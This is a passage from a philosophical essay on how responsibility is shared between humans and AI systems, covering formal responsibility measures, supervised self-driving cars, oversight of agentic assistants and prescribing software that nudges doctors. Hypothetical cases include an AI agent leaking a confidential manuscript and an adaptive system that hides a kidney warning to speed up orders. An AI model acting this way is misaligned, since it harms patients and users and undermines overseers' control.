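### How close the outcome came to depending on one party

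The strict definition gives only a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k+1) for any party that was a cause and 0 for everyone else, where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on what this party did. If a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by six votes to five, every supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

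For the factories with 10 kilograms each, k is 0 because the fish would have lived if either factory had held back, with nothing else changed. Each factory therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1. For the two workers, k is 1 because the explosion would depend on the first worker's choice only after one change, the second worker pressing her button. Each worker therefore has a degree of 1/(1+1), or 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 for the factories and 1 for the workers, which fits the point that responsibility has no fixed total.

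The formula gives both workers some responsibility where the strict definition gives them none, but a degree of 1/2 doesn't mean that each deserves half the blame. If the second worker had pressed her button, the first would have had a degree of 1 for reading the same magazine with the same knowledge of the danger. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which moral judgements seem to need. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a lazy colleague from a jammed button, because in either case one change would make the worker's choice decisive.

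They measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose the first worker thought there was an even chance that her colleague would press. If she doesn't press, she should expect a degree of 1 in half the cases and 1/2 in the other half, an average of 3/4. The figure is the same whether the colleague turns out to be lazy, conscientious or a jammed mechanism. It seems a better guide to how badly she behaved, but we can't tell from it whether she is responsible for the explosion that actually happened.

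### Whether one could have avoided contributing

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, propose a different test of whether someone had an alternative. They ask whether the person could have avoided being a cause of the harm, even if it would have happened anyway. In one of their examples, two snipers shoot the same man. The first cannot stop the second from shooting, so he cannot save the victim. But he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing, and Braham and van Hees consider that enough to make him responsible.

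They use the same test for a cause as Porter and colleagues. An action's *avoidance potential* is the number of situations the others might realistically bring about in which someone who takes that action is not a cause of the harm. A person is responsible if her free choice was a cause of the harm and a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

Suppose the second party in each case might do either the right or the wrong thing. For the first factory, holding back has an avoidance potential of 2, because it doesn't contribute to killing the fish whatever the second factory does. Dumping has a potential of 1, because the fish survive if the second factory holds back. Holding back has the higher potential, so the factory is responsible. For the first worker, pressing her button also has a potential of 2. If her colleague doesn't press, the plant explodes, but the first worker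 did nothing to cause it. Not pressing has a potential of 0, because it ensures an explosion whatever her colleague does. The worker is therefore responsible too. Unlike the strict definition, the test gives the expected answer in both cases.

The word "reasonable" excludes alternatives that nobody could demand. If a driver hands his car to an armed robber, who then uses it to rob a bank, the driver contributes to the robbery. He could have avoided contributing only by risking his life, so Braham and van Hees don't hold him responsible.

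The later version of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, published in *Mind*, also applies the approach to Frankfurt's example. Jones could not have prevented the poisoning, but if Jones had been about to decide against it, Black would have forced him to do it, and the act would not have come from Jones's own choice. In that sense Jones could have avoided contributing. Fischer has objected to replies of this kind, arguing that merely showing a sign that triggers Black's intervention is too slight an alternative to explain why Jones is responsible. Even if Fischer is right about the explanation, Frankfurt's example is no longer a clear case of responsibility without the ability to avoid contributing.

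Critics also dispute the causal part of the test. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) calls Braham and van Hees's account the most influential formal treatment that covers both causation and knowledge, but rejects its definition of a cause. Braham and van Hees themselves point out a difficulty with conditional plans. Suppose an assassin plans to shoot a man unless someone else has already poisoned him. Someone has, so the assassin doesn't shoot. Because his plan was enough to guarantee the death, the definition would wrongly count him as a cause. They recommend applying the test to what people actually do at each stage. On that approach, a standby system that would have steered a car into a wall if the driver hadn't done so first is not a cause of the crash.

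The case of the jammed button is harder. The worker's failure to press was enough to ensure an explosion, and she could have avoided that failure, so the test seems to make her responsible even though her button was useless. Braham and van Hees deal only with people who know the outcome of each combination of actions, and she doesn't know about the jam. If they extended their account to her unchanged, they would have to reject Sartorio's verdict.

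### The senses of "able to intervene" compared

| | Two factories, 10 kg each | Two workers, two buttons | One worker, one jammed button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one party have prevented the harm alone? | Yes, either | No | No |
| Could the parties have prevented it together? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could each have avoided contributing? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if not pressing counts as contributing |
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 for the worker |
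| Responsible for the harm? | Both (Jiang and Naumov) | Both (Sartorio) | Not the worker (Sartorio) |

The ability to prevent a harm alone can't be a general requirement for responsibility, because the two workers are responsible without it. The ability to prevent the harm together isn't a general requirement either, although it matches the verdicts about responsibility in all three of these cases. Anna and the falling rifle could not have saved their victim together, because a rifle has no control over whether it falls, but Anna is still responsible for shooting him.

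In every case where someone seems responsible, including Anna's, that person could have avoided contributing. This is the only one of the three abilities that responsibility could plausibly require of everyone. For people who merely fail to stop a harm, responsibility also seems to require that the harm would not have happened if they and the others involved had all done what they should.

### A driver and a driving system

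The same distinctions apply to a car that drives itself while a person supervises. Suppose the car is approaching a cyclist on a clear road, and both the system and the person have plenty of time to brake. If neither brakes, either could have prevented the crash alone, so the case resembles that of the factories.

Suppose a lorry has broken down beyond a bend. The car's radar can detect it before the driver can see it, but only the driver can steer round it, so the crash can be avoided only if the system gives a warning and the driver responds. The system gives no warning, and the driver is asleep and would not have heard one. As with the buttons, neither could have prevented the crash alone. If the warning failed because of a random electrical fault, then by Sartorio's reasoning the driver is responsible for sleeping but not for the crash. If it failed because the manufacturer had ignored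 reports of the fault, the driver and the people at the manufacturer may both be responsible for the crash.

The system also comes first in the sequence. On Jiang and Naumov's definition, it would be second-order responsible for the crash if the driver had been awake, because a warning would have enabled her to prevent it. But their definitions apply to any agent that chooses between actions, and don't settle whether that agent can be blamed.

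In other cases the driver has a brake pedal but cannot use it in time. Her take-over time is the time she needs to regain control after the car asks her to, which includes looking up, working out what is happening and moving her hands and feet. Suppose the car is travelling at 72 kilometres an hour, or 20 metres a second, and sounds a warning 60 metres from an obstacle, which it will reach in three seconds. A driver who needs four seconds to take over can do nothing before the impact, even though, according to the manual, she can override the system at any time.

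A driver who needs only two seconds will have 20 metres left when she starts to brake. On a dry road, with the car slowing by 8 metres a second every second, she needs 25 metres to stop. She will still hit the obstacle, but at about 32 kilometres an hour instead of 72, which may prevent a death. Whether she was able to intervene therefore depends on which outcome we mean. A driver who had time to reduce the injuries and didn't try may be responsible for how serious they were, even if she isn't responsible for the collision.

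It is also not always reasonable to expect someone to use an override. If the only way to avoid a damaged bumper is to swerve towards a crowded pavement, a driver who leaves the system alone has done nothing wrong. The driver could have intervened only in the formal sense that the robber's victim could have refused to hand over his car.

The condition is much easier for the machine to meet. A program that steers into a cyclist could usually have avoided contributing by issuing a different command. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* assumes this control whenever a system is running successfully. But a guide dog can meet the condition too, and nobody thinks it deserves moral blame. In practice, the condition excuses many human supervisors and almost no machines, which is odd for a condition meant to determine when the two share responsibility.

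Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, assign responsibility even when a different action would have changed nothing. They consider an AI system that decides cases when it is confident and refers the others to a person. If a decision is wrong but a person would have made the same mistake, they call the error inevitable. If the system did not refer the case, they still hold it and the designers of the referral mechanism responsible, because they argue that a responsible AI system should always consider whether asking for human help might reduce the risk.

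Failing to ask for help may well be a fault, but it doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for an outcome that help would not have changed. Similarly, someone who doesn't try to save a drowning child is at fault, but isn't thereby responsible for the child's death if hidden sharks would have prevented the rescue. Qi and colleagues also hold the human reviewer responsible for inevitable errors in cases that the system did refer. That seems too harsh if the reviewer could not realistically have reached the right answer.

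### Whether an earlier chance is enough

A driver with no time to brake may have had earlier chances to prevent the crash, such as by keeping her eyes on the road or refusing to use the system in fog. People often trace responsibility back in this way, as when they blame a drunk driver for a crash that he was too drunk to avoid. Tracing normally requires an earlier fault, and it doesn't apply to a driver who took every reasonable precaution and still had only one second to react.

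Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that such a person can still be responsible in one sense. They consider AI agents that carry out long series of actions, such as an assistant that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She can't approve each message without losing the agent's benefit. If she checks only the overall pattern, she may discover too late that it has been turning away her students for weeks. They recommend that she set out in advance the agent's goals, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her, and that she then regularly inspect the results and revise these instructions.

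Suppose she does all this well and the agent still leaks a confidential manuscript, in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she has strict moral answerability for the leak. She owes the manuscript's author an explanation and a justification, although she has done nothing wrong and may deserve no blame. "Strict" comes from law, where strict liability doesn't require intention, recklessness or negligence.

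Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The group leader had no *situational* opportunity, since she could not have recognised the danger and acted on it when the leak occurred. But she had a *prior* opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak, so Baum and colleagues think she is still answerable.

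If a party had a prior opportunity to change the outcome but was not at fault, others can plausibly demand a justification from it but not blame it. For example, if a child breaks an arm at a nursery where the staff took every precaution, the parents can reasonably expect the manager to explain what happened and what the nursery had done to prevent it. "Nobody could have stopped it" would be the beginning of her answer. It would be much less plausible to resent or punish her.

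Nearly everyone had some earlier opportunity to prevent any given harm, if only by persuading the owner not to buy the machine. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms that a person's role requires her to guard against. The group leader is answerable for the leak because protecting confidential work is part of her job, but a colleague who once recommended the software is not answerable. A person's role justifies demanding an answer from her at least as much as her opportunity to prevent the harm does.

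The earlier opportunities to change the outcome belong mainly to people. When the group leader's instructions are adequate but the system fails to follow them, Baum and colleagues hold the system's provider answerable, and they say that several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. They don't include the AI agent among those parties. A machine can in a sense take precautions, such as slowing a car before a blind bend, but they argue that to be answerable it would also need a role that obliged it to protect others and the ability to give its own reasons. In some cases where a supervisor has no time to act, people can therefore still be responsible because they had an earlier opportunity.

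### What the condition should require, and of whom

Strasser says only that both partners must be able to intervene "to a certain extent". If this means that each could have prevented the harm alone, the case of the two workers shows that the condition is false. If it means only that each had some influence on events, a misprinted prescription form would meet it. The most plausible reading is that a party shares responsibility for a harm only if it had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. A party that contributed only by failing to stop the harm shares responsibility only if, in addition, the harm would not have happened had everyone involved done what they should. To be blamed, a party must have had the opportunity to avoid contributing at the time, or have lost it through an earlier fault. To be answerable, it may be enough that the party had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

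Someone who agrees with Frankfurt and rejects Braham and van Hees's treatment of Jones will not accept even this requirement for actions. The requirement for bystanders is easier to defend, because the sharks' presence seems to excuse the swimmer whatever one thinks about Jones. Human supervisors are mostly in the swimmer's position, so there is a good case for applying the requirement to them.

The condition applies to each party separately. Two jointly responsible parties must both meet it, but only because each must be responsible. Strasser applies it to the pair, so if a driver reacts half a second too slowly, neither she nor the car has a share of the responsibility. Nothing in Frankfurt's example or in the cases of the factories, buttons and snipers supports that. The first sniper could have held his fire, and he would be just as responsible if the second were a machine that could only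 shoot.

The exception is when both parties only failed to act, because then a person's responsibility can depend on why the other party failed. The driver who was asleep when her car failed to warn her is responsible for the crash if people at the manufacturer had ignored the fault, but perhaps not if a wire had broken.

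## Whether nudging a person's decision grounds a share

The prescribing system in the hospital ward has nothing like a brake pedal. It can affect the patient only by affecting what the doctor orders. Strasser suggests that this might be enough. If a machine could nudge its human partner by changing how a decision presents itself, she writes, that might count as a subclass of being able to intervene. She leaves the idea there, but the argument it needs is easy to reconstruct:

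1. By ticking a drug in advance, the system can change which drug the doctor orders.
2. The drug she orders can change what happens to the patient.
3. So the system can change what happens to the patient.
4. Anything that can change an outcome while it is still open is able to intervene in it.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose the tick only moves doctors between brands of a drug with the same ingredients. It then changes their choice, and their choice of drug still matters a great deal to patients, but the tick doesn't affect anyone's health. The argument works only if the tick moves some doctors from a safe drug to the harmful one. Whether it does is a question of fact, and for now we can assume that it does.

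If the argument succeeds, the system meets Strasser's condition for sharing responsibility, but it would still need to be a partner with minimal moral agency.

### Who has the last word

The suggestion that nudging counts as intervening is hard to reconcile with Strasser's view that Google Maps is a tool because the driver has the final say. Someone who is nudged always has the final say too. If the driver's final say means that the app doesn't count as intervening, then a pre-ticked box shouldn't count as intervening either.

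Strasser could reply that the app influences the driver only because he earlier decided to listen to it, whereas a nudge needs no such decision. The doctor may never have considered whether to trust the software, and may leave the tick where it is because she is already thinking about the next patient.

This makes the view consistent, but it has an odd result. A system that displayed "we suggest this drug, but have not checked the kidneys" would be a tool, while a system that got the same order by silently ticking a box would be a candidate for partnership. The less chance the doctor had to think about the influence, the more the machine would count as her partner. The same tick could also count as advice for a doctor who takes it as a recommendation and as an intervention for one who barely notices it.

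It seems simpler to treat advice and nudges alike, as ways of affecting an outcome through somebody else's decision. A passenger who misreads the map shares the blame for a resulting crash, although she only gave advice. Whether software shares the blame would then depend on something other than who made the final decision.

### A free decision in between

Many lawyers would say that the doctor's decision breaks the causal link between the software and the harm. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally has this effect. If a man leaves a ladder in his garden and a burglar uses it to break into the house next door, the burglar caused the loss and the ladder's owner only gave him an opportunity. According to Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought the courts' causal principles rest on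 distinctions people make in everyday causal judgements. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, calls their two main principles abnormality and choice, and argues that psychological experiments support both.

The principle of choice doesn't fit the doctor very well, though. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) quotes a version by the legal scholar Glanville Williams, in which a later actor replaces an earlier one only if he is of responsible age and sound mind, is under no pressure from the earlier one, and fully knows what he is doing. The doctor clicked freely but didn't know that the drug would poison her patient, so her click doesn't break the chain by this standard. It might have done so if she had read and understood the kidney results and ordered the drug anyway.

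Blomberg goes further and argues that even another person's free and informed act need not break the moral connection. In one of his cases, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, an armed robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Mouzone will die as a result, and Omar freely chooses to kill Mouzone. In a second case, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success. In both cases, Stringer freely moves his lips or his finger, knowing what he is doing and that it is wrong, and Mouzone dies in roughly the way Stringer intended and foresaw. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, and that Omar is also fully to blame in the first. He knows of no legal system, however, that would convict Stringer for telling Omar the truth.

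One objection is that a free person is a less dependable link in a causal chain than a gun. If Omar had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house, he might have gone home. Nudges are usually even less dependable than a desire for revenge. Blomberg replies that responsibility depends on whether the first person can foresee the result. Someone with perfect knowledge could deliberately kill through a very delicate chain of events and be just as much to blame as if the chain were dependable.

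This reply helps a nudger who can't foresee much. Suppose a tick raises the chance of a harmful order from 30 to 45 per cent. Someone who ticks the box once has no good reason to expect it to make a difference. But a firm that installs the tick for a thousand such orders should expect about 150 extra harmful ones, even if it can't predict which patients they will affect. Blomberg thinks people can also bear partial blame for recklessly or negligently bringing about another's wrongdoing. A firm that had seen these figures and kept the tick could not excuse itself by pointing out that every doctor was free to change it.

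The argument gives less support to the claim that the software is responsible. It shows that an earlier party who intended the harm, or should have foreseen it, can still be responsible after someone else freely decides to act. One would still have to show that the software intended the harm or should have foreseen it.

### Shelves, weather and systems that adapt

Many things influence choices without being able to intervene. Putting cake on a low shelf makes people less likely to buy it, and rain makes them more likely to take a taxi. If step 4 of the argument means only that something sometimes makes a difference, shelves and rain would count as able to intervene, and the condition would exclude almost nothing.

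An ability to intervene should at least involve selecting one action over another because of its likely effects. By this standard, a program that always ticks the most common drug for a diagnosis is much like a shelf, because it ticks the same drug whatever the doctor does and whatever happens to her patients.

Other systems adapt to each person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this kind of influence a hypernudge. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) describes Big Data techniques that find correlations in data that people could not otherwise observe, and use them to shape the information someone sees when making a decision. The term now often refers to a set of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback.

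A prescribing system of this kind might learn that after six in the evening one doctor accepts whatever drug is already ticked, while another ignores ticks but follows her colleagues. It would tick the drug for the first doctor and show the second a note that most doctors on the ward prescribe it. If she moved the cursor towards a different drug, it could reorder the list. Because the system affects the decision while it is still open, and adjusts to how the doctor responds, it seems fair to say that it can intervene, unlike a shelf.

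Adapting to people doesn't make something responsible for what they do. A cat may learn that miaowing at five in the morning gets only one of its owners out of bed, and from then on miaow only at that one. The cat affects his decision to get up, and it picks him because miaowing at him works. If he is so tired that he crashes his car on the way to work, we might call the cat one of the causes, but we wouldn't say it shares the blame.

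### Who chose the nudge

Perhaps the real nudger is whoever designed the system. Behavioural economists use the term "choice architect" for a person who arranges how options appear to others. *Hypernudge* says algorithmic guidance aims to steer people in directions the choice architect prefers. If a drug company paid a software firm to preselect its product, the people who made the deal chose the nudge, and the program only displayed it.

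The designers of a system that learns may not have chosen the nudge. Suppose engineers instruct a system to reduce the time doctors spend on each order. The system tries different screens and finds that doctors finish fastest when the usual drug is already ticked and the kidney warning is on a second page. No engineer decided to move the warning, and perhaps none knows it moved.

The engineers still decided to reward speed and allowed the system to rearrange a safety warning. If nobody checked the results, we can find someone at fault without blaming the system. The case looks more like a responsibility gap if they tested the screens thoroughly and the warning disappeared only under conditions that no reasonable test would have covered.

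Even if the designers had chosen the nudge, that alone wouldn't clear the system. In another of Blomberg's cases, Stringer leads a criminal organisation and orders Roland, one of its members, to kill Mouzone. Roland can't escape blame by pointing out that the plan was entirely Stringer's. The objection that the program "only displayed" the nudge therefore depends on the view that the program, unlike Roland, isn't a moral agent and so couldn't have refused on moral grounds.

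### When a nudge gives the doctor a duty

For her remark about nudging, Strasser cites *Nudges and other moral technologies in the context of power*, by the philosophers Mark Alfano and Philip Robichaud. Their main claim is a different one, that many nudges assign responsibility to the person nudged. They mean forward-looking responsibility, which is being in charge of seeing that something goes well. An employee who stays in a pension scheme after her employer enrols her by default becomes responsible for managing her savings. A school-leaver who enrols at a university because it sent him a partly completed application form takes on a student's duties, such as not plagiarising.

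On this account, people can accept a responsibility without noticing. By confirming the ticked order, the doctor may be accepting that checking it is now her job. If a pharmacist used to check every order and the hospital has replaced him with a "confirm" button, his responsibility has passed to the doctor. A critic of Strasser could conclude that the nudge gives the doctor more responsibility and leaves none for the machine.

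That conclusion would confuse two kinds of responsibility, being in charge of a check and being to blame for a harm, although someone who neglects the check may become blameworthy. Giving another person a duty also doesn't release the giver from blame. If a manager tells a new employee to lock the warehouse at night but never gives him a key, both may have been in charge of security, but after a burglary we would mostly blame the manager.

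Alfano and Robichaud don't think every assignment of responsibility is legitimate. The nudger must have the moral authority to make it, and the nudged person may be immune from it or may repudiate it later. They think, for instance, that voters should be immune from a government that fills in their ballots in advance, even if they could change the entries. Alfano and Robichaud rank the aims of nudges by how well each aim supports a claim to this authority. Merely producing some benefit for society gives the weakest support, and helping people meet their obligations to others gives the strongest. A default that reminds doctors to check kidneys would rank high. A default that saves the hospital money by making each doctor do the work of a pharmacist is harder to defend, because, as Alfano and Robichaud warn, nudges can burden people with more responsibility than they can reasonably manage.

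Whether people consented to the nudge also matters. In 2010 the citizens of St. Gallen, Switzerland, voted to move to greener energy, and the utility then made a greener, slightly more expensive electricity mix the default. Alfano and Robichaud think the vote gave this nudge democratic legitimacy, and that the same nudge would have been wrong if the vote had gone the other way. A hospital could likewise ask its doctors before changing who checks the orders. If a software update made the change unannounced, a doctor could fairly say she had never agreed to it.

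In all these examples the nudger is a government, an employer or some other institution that can claim authority over people. Software can't claim such authority in a hospital. If the tick gives the doctor a new duty, that duty rests on the hospital's authority, and the hospital is responsible for whether she could carry it out. The account therefore explains how a nudge can make people responsible for more, but it doesn't show that nudging makes a machine responsible.

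### Three ways to count the shares

We can think of a nudger's share of responsibility as taken from the nudged person's share, as added to it, or as always zero. These models give different results if we change who ticked the box. Suppose a colleague with a grudge against the patient ticked the harmful drug, and the doctor saw the same screen as before.

As with the misprinted form, the source of the tick doesn't affect what the doctor knew or how free she was to check, so the colleague's share can't be subtracted from hers. The colleague clearly bears some blame for poisoning the patient, so a nudger's share can't always be zero. When one person nudges another, the nudger's share must therefore be added to the other person's.

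In a case from Blomberg, Stringer deceives Omar into believing that Mouzone murdered his partner, when in fact the death was an accident. The lie perhaps makes Omar less to blame for killing Mouzone, because it affects what Omar knows. Stringer's own blame need not change, because he intends and foresees the same killing whether he lies or tells the truth. The blame Omar loses does not pass to Stringer, so the case does not support the first model, though it may seem to.

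When software ticks the box, its share is either an addition to the doctor's or nil, depending on what the software is like.

### Manipulation and open advice

Advice is open when it gives the doctor a reason she can weigh and reject, for example that a drug is cheaper or works faster. Manipulation, in one common sense, is influence that would be much weaker if she noticed how it worked. A default, such as a box that is already ticked, shares features of both. She can see the tick, but may not realise that she is leaving it there because changing it takes effort.

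Alfano and Robichaud accept that nudges rely on mental quirks that most people are unaware of. They mention the worry that a nudger treats people as objects to be controlled, but don't try to settle whether all nudges are manipulative. They think many nudges engage a person's reasoning and values, even if she isn't conscious of it.

The difference matters most for the doctor's share. If the screen shows "ticked because it is cheapest, kidney function not checked", she has the warning she needs and much less of an excuse. If the system has learned to show her the tick at the end of a shift, when she is least likely to look closely, she has less control over the decision. She may still be to blame for not looking, but we should judge her more gently.

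Openness is a weaker defence for the nudger than one might expect, since Stringer told Omar only the truth. Similarly, a drug salesman who gives a doctor only true information, knowing that it will lead her to harm her patients, can't defend himself by saying he never lied. Manipulating her might be a further wrong, against her as well as the patients. Blomberg points out that deception is typically evidence of ill will, foresight and control, which may be a good reason for the law to treat liars more severely.

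That evidence is much weaker with software. A system that tries a thousand layouts and keeps the ones that get the most clicks may end up exploiting tired doctors without representing that anyone is tired. Its makers may not have intended this either. If they didn't, the doctor was under a manipulative influence that nobody intended, and her excuse is as good as it would be if someone had intended it. We can ask the makers why they used clicks to decide which layouts to keep.

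### Failing to warn

A system can also influence a decision by staying silent. If it has processed the kidney results and displays no warning, it affects the patient through the doctor's decision, as it does with the tick, but by omission. Naumov and Tao (2019) formalize such omissions in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*. They define one party as blamable for an outcome through another if the outcome happened and the first party knew how the second could have prevented it.

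Their example is the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom Prosenjit Poddar killed in California in October 1969. He had told a psychiatrist at a university clinic that he meant to buy a gun and kill her, and the psychiatrist had informed the campus police. Her parents later sued the university. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include warning them.

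Naumov and Tao simplify the case to a game in which the danger comes in either October or November and the parents can take their daughter away in only one of those months. A trip in October would have saved her, but the parents couldn't tell which month was dangerous. They had no plan that they knew would work, so they are not blamable for failing to prevent the murder. The university could tell that the danger was in October, so it knew how the parents could have saved their daughter, although the parents did not.

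In the ward, the software would be in the university's position if it alone had received the kidney results. It could then distinguish this patient from one with healthy kidneys, so in the model's sense it would know that the doctor could prevent the harm by ordering something else. If the results were also one tab away from the doctor, she would have a plan that she knew would work, which is to look first and then decide. Both the software and the doctor would then meet the definition, but neither would if the results were missing from the record.

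The definition is too broad to be an account of moral blame. The parents knew that Poddar could prevent the murder by not committing it, so the definition makes them blamable through him. But nobody would call that a failure to warn, since Poddar didn't need to be told. The definition also doesn't require that the party with the knowledge could pass it on. Someone fails to warn another person only if that person lacked the information and they could have provided it.

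Prescribing software could easily meet these two extra requirements, because the doctor is already looking at its screen. But in the model, knowing something only means being able to tell situations apart, which a database can do. The California ruling applied to therapists, who can understand what a threat means and why the victim should hear about it. In the ward, the people who decided what the system should display had a duty of this kind. The tick beside the drug may even have made their silence worse, because a doctor who sees a drug already selected may assume that the order has been checked, when she would know that an empty form had not been.

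### The doctor case in numbers

Some made-up figures show how much of the harm a nudge might account for. Suppose 100 doctors each treat a patient like this one with no drug ticked, and 30 of them order the harmful drug. Another 100 doctors, who are otherwise comparable, see the harmful drug ticked in advance, and 45 of them order it. The default has produced 15 extra harmful orders. As a fraction of all the harmful orders in the second group, that is

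(45 − 30) / 45 = 1/3.

The default made the difference in at least one third of the harmful choices. The fraction is exactly one third if the default deterred nobody from ordering the drug, but it may have deterred some. Suppose five doctors who would otherwise have ordered the drug distrusted the ticked box and chose something else. Then only 25 of the 45 who ordered it would have done so anyway, and the default made the difference for the other 20, or 4/9. The totals would still be 30 orders without the default and 45 with it.

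The fraction describes a group of decisions. If we know nothing else about a doctor who ordered the ticked drug, there is at least a one in three chance that she would have chosen differently without the tick. This doesn't mean that the tick was a third of the cause of her decision, because without it she would either have ordered the drug or not.

The fraction, here 1/3, also doesn't measure how blame divides between the software and the doctor. A printing error on a paper form could have the same effect on 100 doctors, and the form would deserve no blame. The fraction also depends on factors unrelated to the nudger. If better training meant that only 5 doctors in 100 ordered the drug without the tick and 20 with it, there would still be 15 extra orders, but the fraction would rise to 15/20, or 3/4. The software would have done the same thing as before, so the doctors' greater care can't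 have made it more than twice as blameworthy.

The fraction also depends on what we compare the actual screen with. The software could have ticked a safe drug instead of leaving the box empty. If only 10 doctors in 100 would then have ordered the harmful drug, the choice of default made the difference in at least (45 − 10)/45, or 7/9, of the harmful orders. Whether we should compare the actual screen with an empty box or with a safe default depends partly on what the designers ought to have done, which we can't determine by counting orders.

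The fraction also doesn't measure how much each doctor is to blame. A doctor who was swayed by the tick and one who would have ordered the drug anyway were equally careless if both glanced at the screen and neither opened the kidney results. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) defines the degree of blameworthiness by how large a sacrifice preventing the outcome would have required. Opening the tab would have taken each of the 45 doctors the same few seconds, so a measure of this kind would assign them all the same degree of blame.

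The figures are more useful for deciding what people should do next. A hospital that knew them could expect to avoid about 15 harmful orders in every 100 by removing the tick, and about 35 by ticking the safe drug instead. If it left the screen unchanged and the next patient was harmed, the hospital would be hard to excuse.

### What a nudging system would need

Blomberg lists conditions that are together enough to make someone responsible and blameworthy, though he allows that some of them may not be necessary. Combined with the requirement that a party had a reasonable way to avoid contributing, they suggest what a prescribing system would need in order to share the blame for a harm it caused by nudging:

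1. The tick contributed to this doctor's decision, and through it to the harm.
2. The system selected the tick when it had a reasonable alternative, such as an empty box, and would have selected differently if given a good enough reason.
3. It foresaw, or should have foreseen, that the tick would make a harmful order more likely and that such an order could injure the patient.
4. It understood why it is wrong to steer a doctor into injuring a patient.
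5. Its aims were its own, and nobody had simply installed them by a process that bypassed its reasoning.
6. Ticking the drug was wrong, and showed ill will, indifference or a lack of concern for the patient.

A program with a fixed rule could meet the first condition but hardly any of the others. An adaptive system comes closer to the second, because it would have shown a different screen if the doctor had responded differently. But a doctor's clicking habits are not the relevant kind of reason. One test is to give the system the kidney results and see whether the tick moves. If the tick stays because doctors keep accepting it, the system is responding to clicks rather than to the danger.

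To meet the third condition, the system would have to connect the order with what the drug does to the patient, not just accurately predict what doctors will click. Software that combines the kidney results with a database of side effects might do this in a limited way, and a language model may be able to explain the danger if someone asks. The fourth condition requires the system to understand why the danger matters, and neither of these abilities would show that it does. Véliz would say that it can't understand this without feelings, and Semler would disagree. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about the origin of a robot's goals applies to the fifth condition.

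The last condition may be the hardest to meet. We call a doctor indifferent if she could have cared about her patient and didn't. A syringe isn't indifferent in that sense, and neither is a program with no capacity for concern. A system would need something like that capacity before its lack of concern could be a moral fault.

Only the first two conditions are very relevant to nudging. A machine that itself injected the drug would also have to meet the other four. The doctor's freedom to change the order would not be enough to excuse a system that met them.

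## How much AI systems change what people decide

A nudging system can intervene only if it can move some people to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Researchers test this by exposing randomly chosen people to the influence and comparing them with the rest. Some experiments measure opinions, others measure what people say they would choose, and a few measure what people do. A change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in another.

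### The dispute over nudges

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications reporting experiments on nudges of all kinds, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The average effect was d = 0.43, where d is the difference between the nudged group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ).

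*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the same data, and the average effect fell to 0.04. Keeping only the most precise estimate from each study with several results gave an average of 0.11.

The estimates differ because the two teams disagree about how much unpublished experiments bias the record. Results from small experiments vary a lot by chance, so a small experiment usually reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect. If journals publish those results and researchers don't submit the others, the published record exaggerates the effect. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this bias and called it moderate. They calculated that the true effect could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but kept 0.43 as their main result. Maier and colleagues think it was severe. They combined models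 that estimate how much journals favour significant results with models that estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find, and gave most weight to the models that best predicted the data.

In the hospital example, suppose that 30 doctors in 100 would order the harmful drug from an empty form. By a standard conversion, the uncorrected average effect (d = 0.43) would raise that number to about 48. The corrected averages would raise it to about 34 (d = 0.11) or to 31 or 32 (d = 0.04). The 15 extra orders in the earlier made-up example are close to the increase implied by the uncorrected average, but several times the increases implied by the corrected ones.

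The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than some of their results. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or offer assistance, such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as pre-ticked boxes, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they consider the evidence inconclusive. Effects also varied widely, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

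Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided having to guess what was missing by obtaining the complete records of two North American units that test nudges for governments, covering 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, these nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The smaller effect was still clearly different from zero.

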